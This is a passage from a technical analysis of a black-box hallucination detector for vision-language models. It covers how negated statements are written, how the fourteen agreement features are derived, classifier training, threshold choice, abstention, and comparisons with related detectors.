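| There are exactly five cups | The number of cups is not five | There are exactly four cups | Six cups |
| The cup is to the left of the plate | The cup is not to the left of the plate | The cup is to the right of the plate | The cup is directly behind the plate |
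| The bus is red | The bus is not red | The bus is blue | A green bus |

For the picture with three red cups and two blue ones, a perfect VLM answers "no" to "Are all cups red?" and "False" to "All cups are red". If the detector then uses "No cups are red" as the negation, the VLM answers "False" again. The detector counts this second "False" against the original answer, even though both replies are correct.

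A contrary causes this problem only when the first statement is false. If all the cups are red, "No cups are red" must be false, and an accurate VLM gives the expected True/False replies. Thube's swaps of "left" and "right" were also contraries, but they didn't cause the problem because every original statement was true. A detector can't ensure that the original statement is true, because it doesn't know the right answer. Contraries therefore make correct "no" answers look unreliable but don't affect correct "yes" answers.

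The opposite fault produces True/True. Adding "not" to "Some cups are red" gives "Some cups are not red", and both are true of the mixed cups. The correct negation is "No cups are red", although that sentence is only a contrary of "All cups are red". The cat example can have the same problem, because "A cat is not on the sofa" could describe a second cat on the rug. "There is no cat on the sofa" is a better negation.

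Counts can also be ambiguous, since "There are five cups" can mean exactly five or at least five. If there are six cups on the table, a VLM could accept both this statement and "There are not five cups" by reading "five" as "at least five" in the first and "exactly five" in the second. Writing "exactly" or "at least" into both statements removes the ambiguity. The negation of "at least five" is "fewer than five".

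"Not to the left" covers every other position, including above, behind and directly in front, while "to the right" covers only one of them. A statement about an object's colour or position assumes that the object is there. If the picture has no bus, people may disagree about whether "The bus is not red" is true, so a detector should check whether there is a bus before checking its colour.

Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, make a related distinction between denying that an object exists and denying an attribute, an event or a relation. Finding no skier confirms "a room with no skier", but checking "a skier not looking at the camera" requires finding a skier and then looking more closely at them. The paper's classification leaves out numbers and words such as "all".

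### Checking the generated statements

UHP prompts Phi-2 to assume that the answer is "no", but this instruction alone does not prevent Phi-2 from producing a contrary statement instead of a negation. For the question "Is the motorcycle red?", Phi-2 might produce "The motorcycle is black", which also fits the answer "no". Ezzati and colleagues use templates and examples to limit changes of meaning in the paraphrases, but they do not report checking the statements that Phi-2 produced.

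A larger model with stricter instructions writes negations well. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, gave GPT-4o 9,018 questions about images to negate. They asked for the smallest possible change that would make the right answer wrong and a wrong answer right. They also told it to leave background information alone and to flag any question it could not negate, such as "Find the value of x." That left 7,379 questions. They read 100 of these and found 97 correct. Phi-2's error rate could be considerably higher because it is a much smaller model.

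Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, judged their negated questions on three criteria: correct grammar, a single clear meaning, and the same content as the original apart from the negation. A developer can apply these to UHP's statements and add some checks of the logic:

- Look for a picture that would make both statements true, or both false. If one exists, the second statement is not a negation. A separate language model can do a first pass.
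- Where questions follow fixed templates, as in AMBER, write the statements by rule. "Is there a {object} in this image?" needs no language model to become "There is no {object} in this image."
- Read a sample of pairs for each question type, because errors probably concentrate in counts, positions and words like "all".
- On labelled questions, compare how often each type gets False/False. If count questions get it far more often than object questions do, read those pairs first.

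If no natural negation passes, the fallback is to put "It is not true that" before the statement, as in "It is not true that all cups are red." This form is always logically correct, but it is harder to read, and VLMs already have trouble with simpler negations.

### How well VLMs understand negation

Zhang, Su and colleagues tested 20 VLMs on their 7,379 two-option questions. They changed "Who wrote this book?" to "Who did not write this book?", which swapped the right and wrong options. Qwen2-VL-72B, the best model, scored 92.2% on the original questions and 72.7% on the negated ones. The average drop was 29.7 points. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors were on questions that needed specialist knowledge.

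If Qwen2-VL-72B had always ignored "not", it would have picked the original answer and scored about 8%. If ignoring negations caused its whole decline, it ignored roughly 23% of them.

Improving a model's vision can lower its accuracy on negated questions. In some model families, this accuracy fell as model size increased and recovered only in the largest models. Zhang, Su and colleagues explain the dip by treating answering the plain question and understanding negation as separate skills. A model that gets better at the first but still ignores "not" will more often choose the answer it should avoid. They suggest that a lack of negated examples in training contributes, since only 1.1% of the conversations in LLaVA's fine-tuning data contain the word "not".

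Schmalfuss and colleagues found the same weakness with comparisons such as "Which animal has longer fur?" Inserting "not" scored 0.35 on the scale where rewordings scored 0.63 to 0.78. A high score here means that the answer changed, as it should. Replacing a word with its opposite, such as "longer" with "shorter", scored 0.09, close to chance. On questions from a depth dataset, opposites scored −0.34, so the VLMs kept their original answer about two-thirds of the time. Opposites are therefore a poor way to avoid the word "not". They are also contraries, because "longer" and "shorter" are both false when the two animals have fur of equal length.

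Newer VLMs of moderate size still have the problem. In *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested recent models on NegVQA, where chance accuracy is 50%. They first asked the plain question, then added two lines of help. The first line gave the form of the question, such as "Which X is not Y?", and the second gave a one-sentence strategy that the VLM had written after seeing a few similar questions.

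| Model | Plain question | With the added lines |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision2-8B | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 65.1% | 79.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 51.0% | 54.4% |

The best 8-billion-parameter model now scores as high as a model nine times its size did in 2025. Cai and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions that express negation without "not", "no" or "without". Accuracy on the plain versions ranged from 46.7% to 63.8%, with GPT-4o at 56.6%, so negation was still difficult without an explicit negative word.

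UHP's format is closer to the one in *NegT2IBench* (2026), where VLMs judged whether generated images matched their prompts, including the parts that said what should be absent. The VLMs judged each of these negated parts in both a positive and a negated wording. Qwen3-VL-32B changed its verdict with the wording in 22.5% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 36.4% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 58.9%. The image stayed the same, so the wording caused these changes, apart from any random variation between runs.

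Better-known figures for negation come from CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that it chose the right caption in 82% of cases when that caption was affirmative and 3% when it was negated. These figures are weak evidence about UHP's VLMs because CLIP doesn't write answers. Many VLMs use CLIP's image encoder but read the statement with a separate language model.

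### What models do instead of negating

The October 2026 study by Yoon and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how models mishandle negated questions. They asked eight language models, six of which also accept images, for short answers to questions and their negated versions. When a model had answered the original correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of cases, for example "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" On the two image question sets, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in about 39% and 43% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 26% and 31%.

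They then traced the computation in four open models. The models weakened the retrieval of "Madrid", strengthened the general idea of a city, and promoted a default alternative such as "Paris", whereas a person would presumably recall Madrid and then rule it out. This process fails when the original answer has too much support to suppress, or when the default alternative is the original answer.

Models therefore repeated their original answer more often when they were confident in it. Confident answers are, on average, more often right, so in a VLM that behaves this way, a failed negation could be a sign that the original answer is correct. A simple consistency score would instead count it as a sign of error. This is untested for True/False statements, because the models in this study had to produce an alternative answer and a VLM judging a claim does not.

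### Language errors and visual errors

All this supports an objection to using negation in a hallucination detector. A VLM may recognize the cat but misread "There is no cat on the sofa", so its incoherent replies would reflect weak language skill. Cai and colleagues have good evidence that this happens, because InternVL3-8B gained 14 points from their two added lines, which contained no information about the picture.

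UHP trains its classifier separately for each VLM, so the classifier can learn how that VLM usually fails. InstructBLIP, for example, hallucinated on AMBER when its replies to the affirmative paraphrases agreed strongly with its original answer and its replies to the negated ones did not. If the original answer was "yes", this is the True/True pattern. The classifier can use this pattern without identifying whether language or vision caused it. UHP also scored lower on all three VLMs without the negated groups, so those groups seem to carry information.

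Failed negations help detect wrong answers only if they are more or less common among wrong answers than among right ones. Suppose a VLM gets 800 labelled questions right and 200 wrong, and 30% of the statement-negation pairs are incoherent in both groups. The incoherent pairs then include 240 right answers and 60 wrong ones. Their error rate is 20%, the same as for all the questions, so negation adds nothing. If 60% of the pairs for wrong answers are incoherent instead, the incoherent pairs include 120 wrong answers and their error rate rises to 33%. That is useful, although two-thirds of the incoherent pairs still belong to correct answers. A developer can make this comparison on the labelled questions before training anything.

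Training a classifier for each VLM cannot correct for badly written statements, because a False/False caused by "No cups are red" looks the same in the agreement rates as one caused by confusion over the cat. The classifier also depends on the mix of questions and the version of the VLM used in training. If the provider retrains the VLM and its bias moves from "yes" towards "no", the old classifier will give wrong results.

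## Turning the replies into four groups and fourteen features

The detector now has the VLM's original answer and a list of True/False replies. UHP sorts the replies by what varied (the image or the wording) and by whether the statement was affirmative or negated:

| | Affirmative statement | Negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| Image varies, wording stays fixed | ITA | ITC |
| Wording varies, image stays fixed | FSTA | FSTC |

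IT stands for "image transformation" and FST for "factual statement transformation". The final A or C stands for "affirmative" or "contradictory", UHP's word for negated. ITA holds the replies to "There is a cat on the sofa" for each of the N altered images, and FSTC holds the replies to M paraphrases of "There is no cat on the sofa" for the original image. With N = 10 and M = 4, the four groups contain 28 replies in total.

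Separating image changes from wording changes is useful only if they expose different weaknesses. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with both kinds of change on NaturalBench, a set of simple but deliberately tricky questions about photographs. They counted a question as visually stable if no image edit changed the answer, and as phrasing-stable if no rewording did. The correlation between visual and phrasing stability was only 0.26, so many questions were stable in one way but not the other.

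The model answered 79% of all questions correctly, 85% of the phrasing-stable ones, 88% of the visually stable ones, and 89% of those that were both. Requiring phrasing stability on top of visual stability raised accuracy by only one point. The two kinds of instability overlap less than one might expect, and Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that the model's confidence accounted for about 72% of the statistical dependence between them.

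### Three measures of agreement

Question-aligned agreement (QA) is the share of replies in a group that fit the original answer. If the original answer was "yes", the fitting reply is True for an affirmative statement and False for a negated one. If it was "no", the fitting replies are the other way round. For a group G with n replies, of which a fit:

QA(G) = a / n

Pairwise agreement (PA) ignores the original answer and compares the replies with one another. It is the share of reply pairs that are identical:

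PA(G) = (number of identical pairs) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

The between-group difference (BG) shows how far apart two groups are in their support for the original answer:

BG(G, H) = |QA(G) − QA(H)|

The PA formula printed in Ezzati and colleagues' paper also pairs each reply with itself, but its divisor counts only pairs of different replies, so four identical replies would score 1.67. The version above leaves out the self-pairs, which is presumably what they intended.

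Each of the four groups has one QA and one PA feature, which makes eight. The groups form six pairs, and each pair has one BG feature, which brings the total to fourteen.

PA never reaches 0 in groups of this size. An even split gives a PA of 0.444 for ten replies and 0.333 for four. A PA of 0.5 is therefore close to the minimum for an image group but not for a group of four paraphrases. PA is also not corrected for a VLM that nearly always gives the same reply. If a VLM replied True 95% of the time at random, about 90% of its reply pairs would match.

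### A worked case

Suppose the VLM answers "yes" to "Is there a cat on the sofa?" and then gives these replies:

| Group | Replies | True | Fit "yes" | QA | PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITA | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ITC | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.467 |
| FSTA | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FSTC | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In ITC, the six True replies form 15 identical pairs and the four False replies form 6. That makes 21 of the 45 possible pairs, so PA is 0.467. Subtracting the QA values gives the six differences:

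| | ITC | FSTA | FSTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITA | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| ITC | | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| FSTA | | | 0.75 |

A detector that only reworded the affirmative statement would classify this answer as safe, because all four replies support it. Adding the altered images would hardly change the result, since 13 of the 14 replies to affirmative statements fit "yes". The conflict appears only with negation, where the VLM also accepted "There is no cat on the sofa", or a paraphrase of it, in 9 of 14 replies.

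The conflict is between the affirmative and negated groups. The four differences between an affirmative group and a negated one are large, while the two between groups of the same polarity are 0.1 and 0.15. Changing the image instead of the wording had little effect.

A single pooled score would hide this, because it records only that 18 of the 28 replies, or 64%, fit the original answer.

None of this proves that the sofa is empty, because the VLM may detect the cat and still tend to agree with whatever it reads. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a similar tendency in text-only models. When asked separately whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it, these models often answer yes to both or no to both, and they do so consistently when asked again. Asking the opposite question therefore exposes the tendency, while repeating the same question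 would not.

The same study points out that a "yes" can reflect a judgement, a preference for the word, or a preference for the option printed first. UHP's prompt always prints "True" before "False", so a VLM that favours the first option would look like one that agrees with everything. A developer can check for this by reversing the order in a sample of queries.

### Fourteen features from four numbers

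Ezzati and colleagues do not mention it, but their formulas imply that four of the fourteen features, the QA values, determine the other ten.

PA depends on QA because there are only two possible replies. Any two replies that fit the original answer are identical, and so are any two that don't fit. The only unequal pairs combine a fitting reply with an unfitting one, and there are a(n − a) of them. Subtracting their share from 1 and writing a as n × QA gives:

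PA = 1 − 2n × QA × (1 − QA) / (n − 1)

For ITC, this is 1 − 20 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 9 = 0.467, as before. Each BG is defined as the difference between two QA values, so the four QA values and the group sizes determine the whole vector. With ten images and four paraphrases, only 11 × 11 × 5 × 5 = 3,025 vectors are possible. With two images and two paraphrases, there are 81. If the VLM could also reply "unsure", two unfitting replies might differ, and QA would no longer determine PA.

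The ten derived features cannot improve the best possible detector. The best ranking sorts answers by their probability of error given the features, and that probability is the same given the other four features or all fourteen. An added feature that does not change this probability does not change the highest achievable AUC-ROC either. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses this step in a proof about image classifiers.

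An eleventh altered image could add information that a fifteenth feature calculated from the existing replies could not, because the reply to it would be a new measurement. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) shows that two variables that look redundant can still be more useful together than either is alone if their noise is independent. Averaging n such variables reduces the noise by a factor of √n.

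Derived features can still help a classifier that is limited in the patterns it can learn. Suppose that a detector uses two QA values and has seen three answers:

| Answer | QA, affirmative | QA, negated | BG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Wrong | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A linear classifier scores each answer by adding up its weighted features. The right answer's two QA values lie exactly halfway between those of the two wrong answers, so under any weighting its score is the average of theirs and can never be below both. Adding BG as a third feature lets the classifier separate the right answer from the wrong ones. PA does the same for a group of evenly mixed replies, because QA is then in the middle of its range while PA is at its lowest.

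Guyon and Elisseeff recommend combining features in this way when the original ones depend on each other, and note that it lets a linear method capture non-linear patterns. How much the combined features help depends on the classifier. Heaton (2017), in *An Empirical Analysis of Feature Engineering for Predictive Modeling*, generated datasets that each favoured one type of constructed feature, and found that models differed in which types they could use. A model that can build a feature itself does not need it as an input. A decision tree, for instance, can reproduce PA by splitting QA in two places. It needs many more splits to approximate BG, because each split uses one feature and BG compares two.

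Adding the BG features improved detection in UHP's tests. The improvement must come from easier learning with a limited number of labelled questions, from the choice of classifier, or from chance, because the BG features add no new evidence about the image. Training a flexible classifier on the four QA values alone, with the same questions, would show how much the other ten features contribute.

PA and BG also stay the same if every reply contradicts the original answer instead of supporting it. In both cases, all the PA values are 1 and all the BG values are 0. Only QA changes, from 1 to 0. A detector without QA would therefore miss unanimous contradiction, the strongest sign in the replies that the original answer is wrong.

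### What the features leave out

The vector omits the original answer itself. QA records whether the replies fit that answer, but not whether it was "yes" or "no", and this merges two opposite biases:

| Original answer | Reply to the affirmative statement | Reply to the negated statement | QA, affirmative | QA, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | True | True | 1 | 0 |
| No | False | False | 1 | 0 |
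| Yes | False | False | 0 | 1 |
| No | True | True | 0 | 1 |

The features are the same whether a VLM answers "yes" and then agrees with everything or answers "no" and then denies everything, but the two answers may differ greatly in how likely they are to be wrong. Suppose a VLM answers 2,000 questions, half of which have the label "yes". It answers "yes" 1,300 times, of which 350 are wrong (27%), and "no" 700 times, of which 50 are wrong (7%). Ranking every "yes" as riskier than every "no", with ties counted as half, gives an AUC-ROC of 64% without further queries.

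The direction of the bias differs between VLMs, so a classifier has to learn the meaning of the original answer separately for each one. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction also differs between text-only models. Adding the original answer takes one feature, coded 0 or 1. A linear classifier would also need the product of that feature with each QA value, so that the same agreement rate can count differently after a "yes" and after a "no".

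The vector also doesn't record which replies belong to the same altered image. Suppose the original answer was "yes" and QA is 0.5 in both ITA and ITC. The VLM may have consistently reported a cat in five copies and consistently reported no cat in the other five. Or it may have replied True to both statements for five copies and False to both for the other five, contradicting itself on all ten. Every feature is the same in the two cases. Negation is meant to reveal contradictions, so a natural addition is the share of copies on which the two replies conflict, which can be calculated from the existing replies.

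QA also gives every edit the same weight, although some edits change answers far more often than others. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that rotating the image by 30 degrees changed Phi-3.5-Vision's answer in 16% of cases, while shrinking it slightly did so in 2%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, both figures were 8%. An edit's effect also depends on the kind of image. When Kalita and Singh tested image classifiers, JPEG compression flipped 21.7% of predictions on one set of small photographs and 2.3% on retinal scans, while faint noise flipped 6.1% on the photographs and 21.9% on the scans.

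A developer can replace the average with one feature per edit, set to 1 if the reply fits the original answer and 0 if it doesn't. Ten edits and two polarities give 20 features, which may be too many for a small training set. As a compromise, the developer can calculate QA separately for a few families of edits, such as blur, colour and position.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tried something similar. They recorded whether small open VLMs stayed stable under each type of change, then trained a linear classifier on these records to predict when Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. At 92% precision, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, while using Gemini's own confidence identified 21%. The result supports the idea that keeping the types separate is workable, but Rosenfeld and colleagues did not report a comparison with a simple average over all types.

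The features also leave out the type of question, which affects how unusual a flip is. On SEED-Bench, shifting the image sideways changed at least one answer for 31% of counting questions but only 14% of questions about the overall scene, so one flip should probably raise more suspicion on a scene question than on a counting question. The detector can identify the type from the question's wording, so adding it as a categorical feature does not require access to the VLM's internals.

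Question type is a risky feature on AMBER, however, because all of AMBER's existence questions have the label "no". A classifier given both the question type and the original answer would score perfectly on those questions without using any of the replies. PhD is better for testing these two features because it has matched "yes" and "no" questions.

Adding such features is technically simple. *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) describes a text-only detector that turns the responses to six kinds of prompt change into features for a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. A developer can add more features without changing the method, and the weights show which ones matter for each model and dataset.

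To test whether an addition helps, a developer trains the classifier with and without it on the same questions and compares the two versions on the same test set. To see how much the difference varies by chance, the developer redraws the test questions at random many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both AUC-ROC scores each time. Kalita and Singh used a more elaborate version of this resampling to compare scores. They also found that a plausible feature can make almost no difference. When they gave a logistic model the share of edits that left a prediction unchanged, in addition to two confidence scores, its AUC-ROC changed by 0.001.

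### High FSTA with low FSTC

Ezzati and colleagues argue that the combination of groups matters more than any single group. Their evidence is a set of density plots for InstructBLIP-7B on AMBER. Each plot is a grid with the QA of one group on each axis, and the colour of each cell shows the percentage of answers that fall in it. Hallucinated and correct answers occupy different regions.

Hallucinations occurred at both low and high QA in ITC. In FSTA, some hallucinations had high QA and some correct answers had low QA. The clearest sign of hallucination was high QA in FSTA together with low QA in FSTC. The paper's description of FSTA is ambiguous, since one sentence seems to treat very high QA as a sign of hallucination by itself, but the paper concludes that the combination with low QA in FSTC is more informative.

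Invented figures for 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, show how this can happen:

| | High FSTC | Low FSTC |
|---|---|---|
| High FSTA | 50 wrong of 500 (10%) | 75 wrong of 150 (50%) |
| Low FSTA | 45 wrong of 150 (30%) | 30 wrong of 200 (15%) |

Of the 650 answers with high FSTA, 19% are wrong, about the same as the 20% overall. Of the 350 with low FSTC, 30% are wrong. Of the answers with both high FSTA and low FSTC, half are wrong. Guyon and Elisseeff note that a variable can be useless by itself but useful together with others. The BG between FSTA and FSTC is large in the two cells with the highest error rates, so even a linear classifier can use the pattern.

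If right answers far outnumber wrong ones overall, a corner of a plot where hallucinations cluster can still contain mostly right answers, so the plots alone do not give the probability of error.

The pattern could also arise if a VLM replies True to every statement, whatever the image shows. Its QA is then 1 in FSTA and 0 in FSTC after a "yes", and the reverse after a "no". The two values reveal only the original answer, which the vector was supposed to omit. If the VLM is also biased towards "yes", its errors will mostly have high FSTA and low FSTC, and many of its correct "no" answers will have low FSTA, as in the plots. In the example with 2,000 questions, such replies would give the detector an AUC-ROC of 64% without any information about the image.

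The effect could contribute even if InstructBLIP is less extreme than this. Ezzati and colleagues do not report how often it replied True overall, so the size of the effect is unknown. A direct control would be to train one classifier on the original answer alone and another on the original answer plus the fourteen features. The gap between their scores would measure what the replies add beyond the VLM's tendency to answer "yes".

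## Training the classifier, setting the threshold and counting the cost

A classifier takes the fourteen features and learns from labelled examples how often each combination accompanies a wrong answer. Ezzati and colleagues use 80% of the 2,000 questions from each benchmark for training and validation, and the other 400 for the final test. Each part has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" labels.

Right and wrong answers are not balanced in this way, and the paper does not give the VLMs' error rates. A VLM that gets 20% of questions wrong produces 320 wrong answers among the 1,600, while one that gets 5% wrong produces 80. A developer would need 6,400 labelled questions to collect 320 errors from the more accurate VLM.

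The main text mentions eight types of classifier, but the appendix lists nine, perhaps because the text counts the two versions of XGBoost as one:

| Family | How it scores an answer | Classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds up weighted features | Logistic regression, ridge classifier, XGBoost with a linear booster |
| Kernel | Compares the answer with similar training examples | Support vector machine |
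| Tree | Splits features at cut-off values | Decision tree, random forest, gradient boosting, AdaBoost, XGBoost with trees |

The appendix also lists settings for each type of classifier, such as the maximum depth of a tree. Trying every combination would produce 181 candidates. Ezzati and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest AUC-ROC on the validation questions, but do not say which type this was for each VLM. The best of 181 validation scores is probably too high by chance, so the separate test set is essential.

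A small classifier suits this task because there are only 1,600 training examples. Logistic regression fits just fifteen numbers, one weight per feature and a constant. A large neural network could memorise the examples without finding a pattern that holds for new ones. At UHP's smallest setting, only 81 feature vectors are possible, so a developer could almost replace the classifier with a count of how often each vector came with a wrong answer. The largest setting has 3,025 possible vectors, more than there are training examples, so the classifier has to generalise from similar vectors.

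If the sample was spread evenly over AMBER's 1,004 images, about 80% of the test questions would share an image with a training question. UHP's features do not identify the image, which limits the harm from this overlap, but a developer who adds features should keep all questions about one image in the same part of the split.

### Labels from the monitored model

UHP's classifier learns how one particular VLM fails, so the developer has to collect that VLM's replies as well as benchmark labels. At the largest setting, collecting the replies takes 60,000 VLM calls for 2,000 questions. Khan and Fu wanted to avoid this kind of expense.

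Ezzati and colleagues describe the training as a one-off step for each VLM, but the developer has to repeat it when the VLM changes. The developer can reuse the questions, labels, altered images and paraphrases, but not the VLM's replies. If the provider can change the model without notice, the developer can periodically rerun a few hundred labelled questions and check whether the detector still ranks wrong answers above right ones.

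UHP might need less retraining than its name suggests. In text-only tests, *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* found that a logistic regression trained on one language model's answers transferred well to other models on the same dataset, and that similar features mattered for each model. Ezzati and colleagues test transfer between benchmarks, but not between VLMs.

Unsupervised scores, such as VL-Uncertainty's entropy, need no labels, but they fail when inconsistent answers are not more likely to be wrong. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per question from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and computed semantic entropy. Its AUC-ROC was between 63% and 74% on three sets of short-answer questions, but 48% on a set of hard questions. On one benchmark within the hard set it was 40%, so the more consistent answers were, if anything,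 more often wrong. Unlike a fixed score, a trained classifier can learn such a reversal from labels.

### Pinocchio and CLOSE

Pinocchio is a separate model that reads a question and another model's answer, then estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It needs no further calls to the model that gave the answer. Hayes and colleagues trained it on 32,419 labelled answers from seven models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 20 benchmarks. The main version has 8 billion parameters and also reads images, while the released version has 0.8 billion and reads only text.

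On new questions answered by the same seven models, Pinocchio's AUC-ROC was 86%. On thirteen models absent from its training, the average was 81%, ranging from 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user can therefore get a useful ranking of a new model's answers without collecting labels first. The variety of the training models was important. When Pinocchio was trained on only the four strongest, its average AUC-ROC on eleven unseen models was 65%.

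Some of this success comes from recognising hard questions. Pinocchio's input includes the name of the benchmark, and the share of correct answers varied from 17% on one benchmark to 88% on another. Removing the names of the benchmark and the answering model lowered AUC-ROC from 86% to 81%. Hayes and colleagues also tested Pinocchio on 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others incorrectly. Its AUC-ROC for ranking answers to the same question was 73%, so it also gets information from the answers themselves.

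A one-word "yes" would give Pinocchio much less to read, and cutting the answers to 200 characters already lowered its AUC-ROC to 79%. For UHP's questions, the version that reads images would have to judge mostly from the picture, like a second VLM answering the same question, and the text-only version could not check the picture. Pinocchio also has trouble with visual errors. Of 48 wrong answers that it rated more than 90% likely to be correct, 23 came from four visual benchmarks.

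*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) goes further in avoiding labels, but its method is white-box. It checks image descriptions while the VLM writes them. When the VLM mentions an object, the method separately prompts the VLM about whether the object is in the image and reads the probability of "yes". It combines this probability with a hidden-state score learned from automatically generated labels. If the combined risk is too high, it deletes the object from the description and makes the VLM continue with different words.

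CLOSE needs only 100 to 200 unlabelled images to start working on a new dataset, although Wang and Lai used human labels during development to choose which layers of the VLM to read. The method also requires access to hidden states and output probabilities, and control over which words the VLM may write, so it cannot run through an ordinary API. It would not help with UHP's task either, because a "yes" or "no" answer names no object and so never triggers the check.

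### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold for the classifier's risk score depends on the cost of a missed error and the cost of a false alarm. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, leaving it alone costs p × C(miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C(alarm). Flagging is cheaper when:

p > C(alarm) / (C(alarm) + C(miss))

If a missed error is four times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should flag any answer with more than a 20% chance of being wrong.

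This rule works only if the scores are true probabilities, which UHP's may not be. Ezzati and colleagues give wrong and right answers equal total weight when they train logistic regression, the support vector machine and the random forest. If 20% of the training answers are wrong, each wrong answer counts four times as much as a right one. This weighting multiplies the odds of error that logistic regression predicts by about four, so a true probability of 20% appears as 50%. A developer who applied the 20% threshold directly to these scores would flag every answer with more than about a 6% chance of being wrong.

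A safer way is to try several thresholds on labelled answers that the classifier has not trained on and add up the costs. Here are three thresholds for an invented detector and 2,000 answers, 400 of them wrong. The last three columns give the total cost in units of one false alarm:

| Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 4 | Cost if a miss costs 10 |
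|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 160 | 240 | 64 | 304 | 1,024 | 2,464 |
| Medium | 280 | 120 | 240 | 360 | 720 | 1,440 |
| Low | 360 | 40 | 640 | 680 | 800 | 1,040 |

Each threshold is the cheapest for one of the three costs.

Setting a threshold therefore requires some labelled answers, even when ranking does not. On four open models that Pinocchio had not seen, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by 26 percentage points on average. Hayes and colleagues reduced the difference to between 6 and 8 points by correcting the probabilities with 100 labelled answers from each model.

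Another option is to flag a fixed share of answers, starting with the riskiest. Wang and Lai do this because raw probabilities aren't comparable across VLMs. Rejecting 35% of object mentions would have required a "yes" threshold of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. With a fixed share, the actual rejection rate stayed within 3.3 percentage points of the target in all 18 test runs.

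A black-box detector can use the same rule without labels, and the rule suits a team that can review only a limited number of answers a day. But it controls only the amount of review and doesn't limit the number of errors. If the team flags 20% of answers and only 5% of all answers are wrong, at least three-quarters of the flags will be false alarms, however good the detector is.

### Precision falls as the VLM improves

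The same effect occurs with a fixed threshold. At the medium threshold in the table, the detector catches 70% of the errors and raises false alarms on 15% of the right answers. If these two rates stay the same but the VLM makes fewer errors, precision falls:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (400 of 2,000) | 280 | 240 | 54% |
| 5% (100 of 2,000) | 70 | 285 | 20% |

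Four out of five flags are now false, although the detector separates right from wrong answers as well as before. To get back to 54% precision, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 15% to about 3% while still catching 70% of the errors.

A VLM may make fewer errors in ordinary use than on an adversarial benchmark such as PhD. A classifier trained on the benchmark would then overestimate the risk that each answer is wrong and flag too many. The developer should estimate the error rate from a random sample of answers given in ordinary use and set the threshold again.

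### Abstaining from risky answers

The system can send the answers it flags to a person or withhold them, which researchers call abstention or selective prediction. Khan and Fu proposed this use of consistency for black-box VLMs in an early paper, *Selective Prediction For Open-Ended Question Answering in Black-Box Vision-Language Models*. Two numbers describe the result: coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

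When 20% of answers are wrong, the detector above withholds 520 of 2,000 answers. It returns the other 1,480, of which 120 are wrong, so coverage is 74% and risk falls from 20% to 8%. When 5% are wrong, coverage is 82% and risk falls from 5% to 1.8%. Abstention can still be useful when precision is low, but at the 5% error rate the system withholds 285 correct answers to avoid 70 wrong ones.

Since each question has only two possible answers, the system could also reverse the flagged answers. At 54% precision, this corrects 280 wrong answers but makes 240 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 80% to 82%. At 20% precision, reversing lowers accuracy from 95% to 84%. Reversing an answer makes sense only if it is more likely wrong than right, whereas abstaining can be worthwhile when the probability of error is much lower.

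Khan and Fu tested abstention with BLIP on OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge. If they allowed 20% of the given answers to be wrong, BLIP could answer 25% of all questions. Among the questions where its answer stayed the same across five rephrasings, it could answer 44%. Only about 40% of the questions were that consistent, so that 44% amounts to roughly 18% of the whole set. Requiring full consistency picked out a group of questions on which BLIP was more reliable, but it did not let BLIP answer more questions overall.

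On AdVQA, where people had written questions to make models fail, consistency helped even less. At a risk of 40%, coverage was 51% for all questions and 53% for the fully consistent ones. At a risk of 30%, coverage was 9% for all questions and 4% for the fully consistent ones.

If people check the flagged answers, the benefit is the work they save. Hayes and colleagues report that reviewers following Pinocchio's ranking had to check 79% of answers to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 100% in random order. The 100% figure seems too high, because about 53% of the answers were correct to begin with. If reviewers correct every error they see, checking a random 89% would be enough, and the saving would be about 11% of the work, not the 21% they report.

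### Counting the calls

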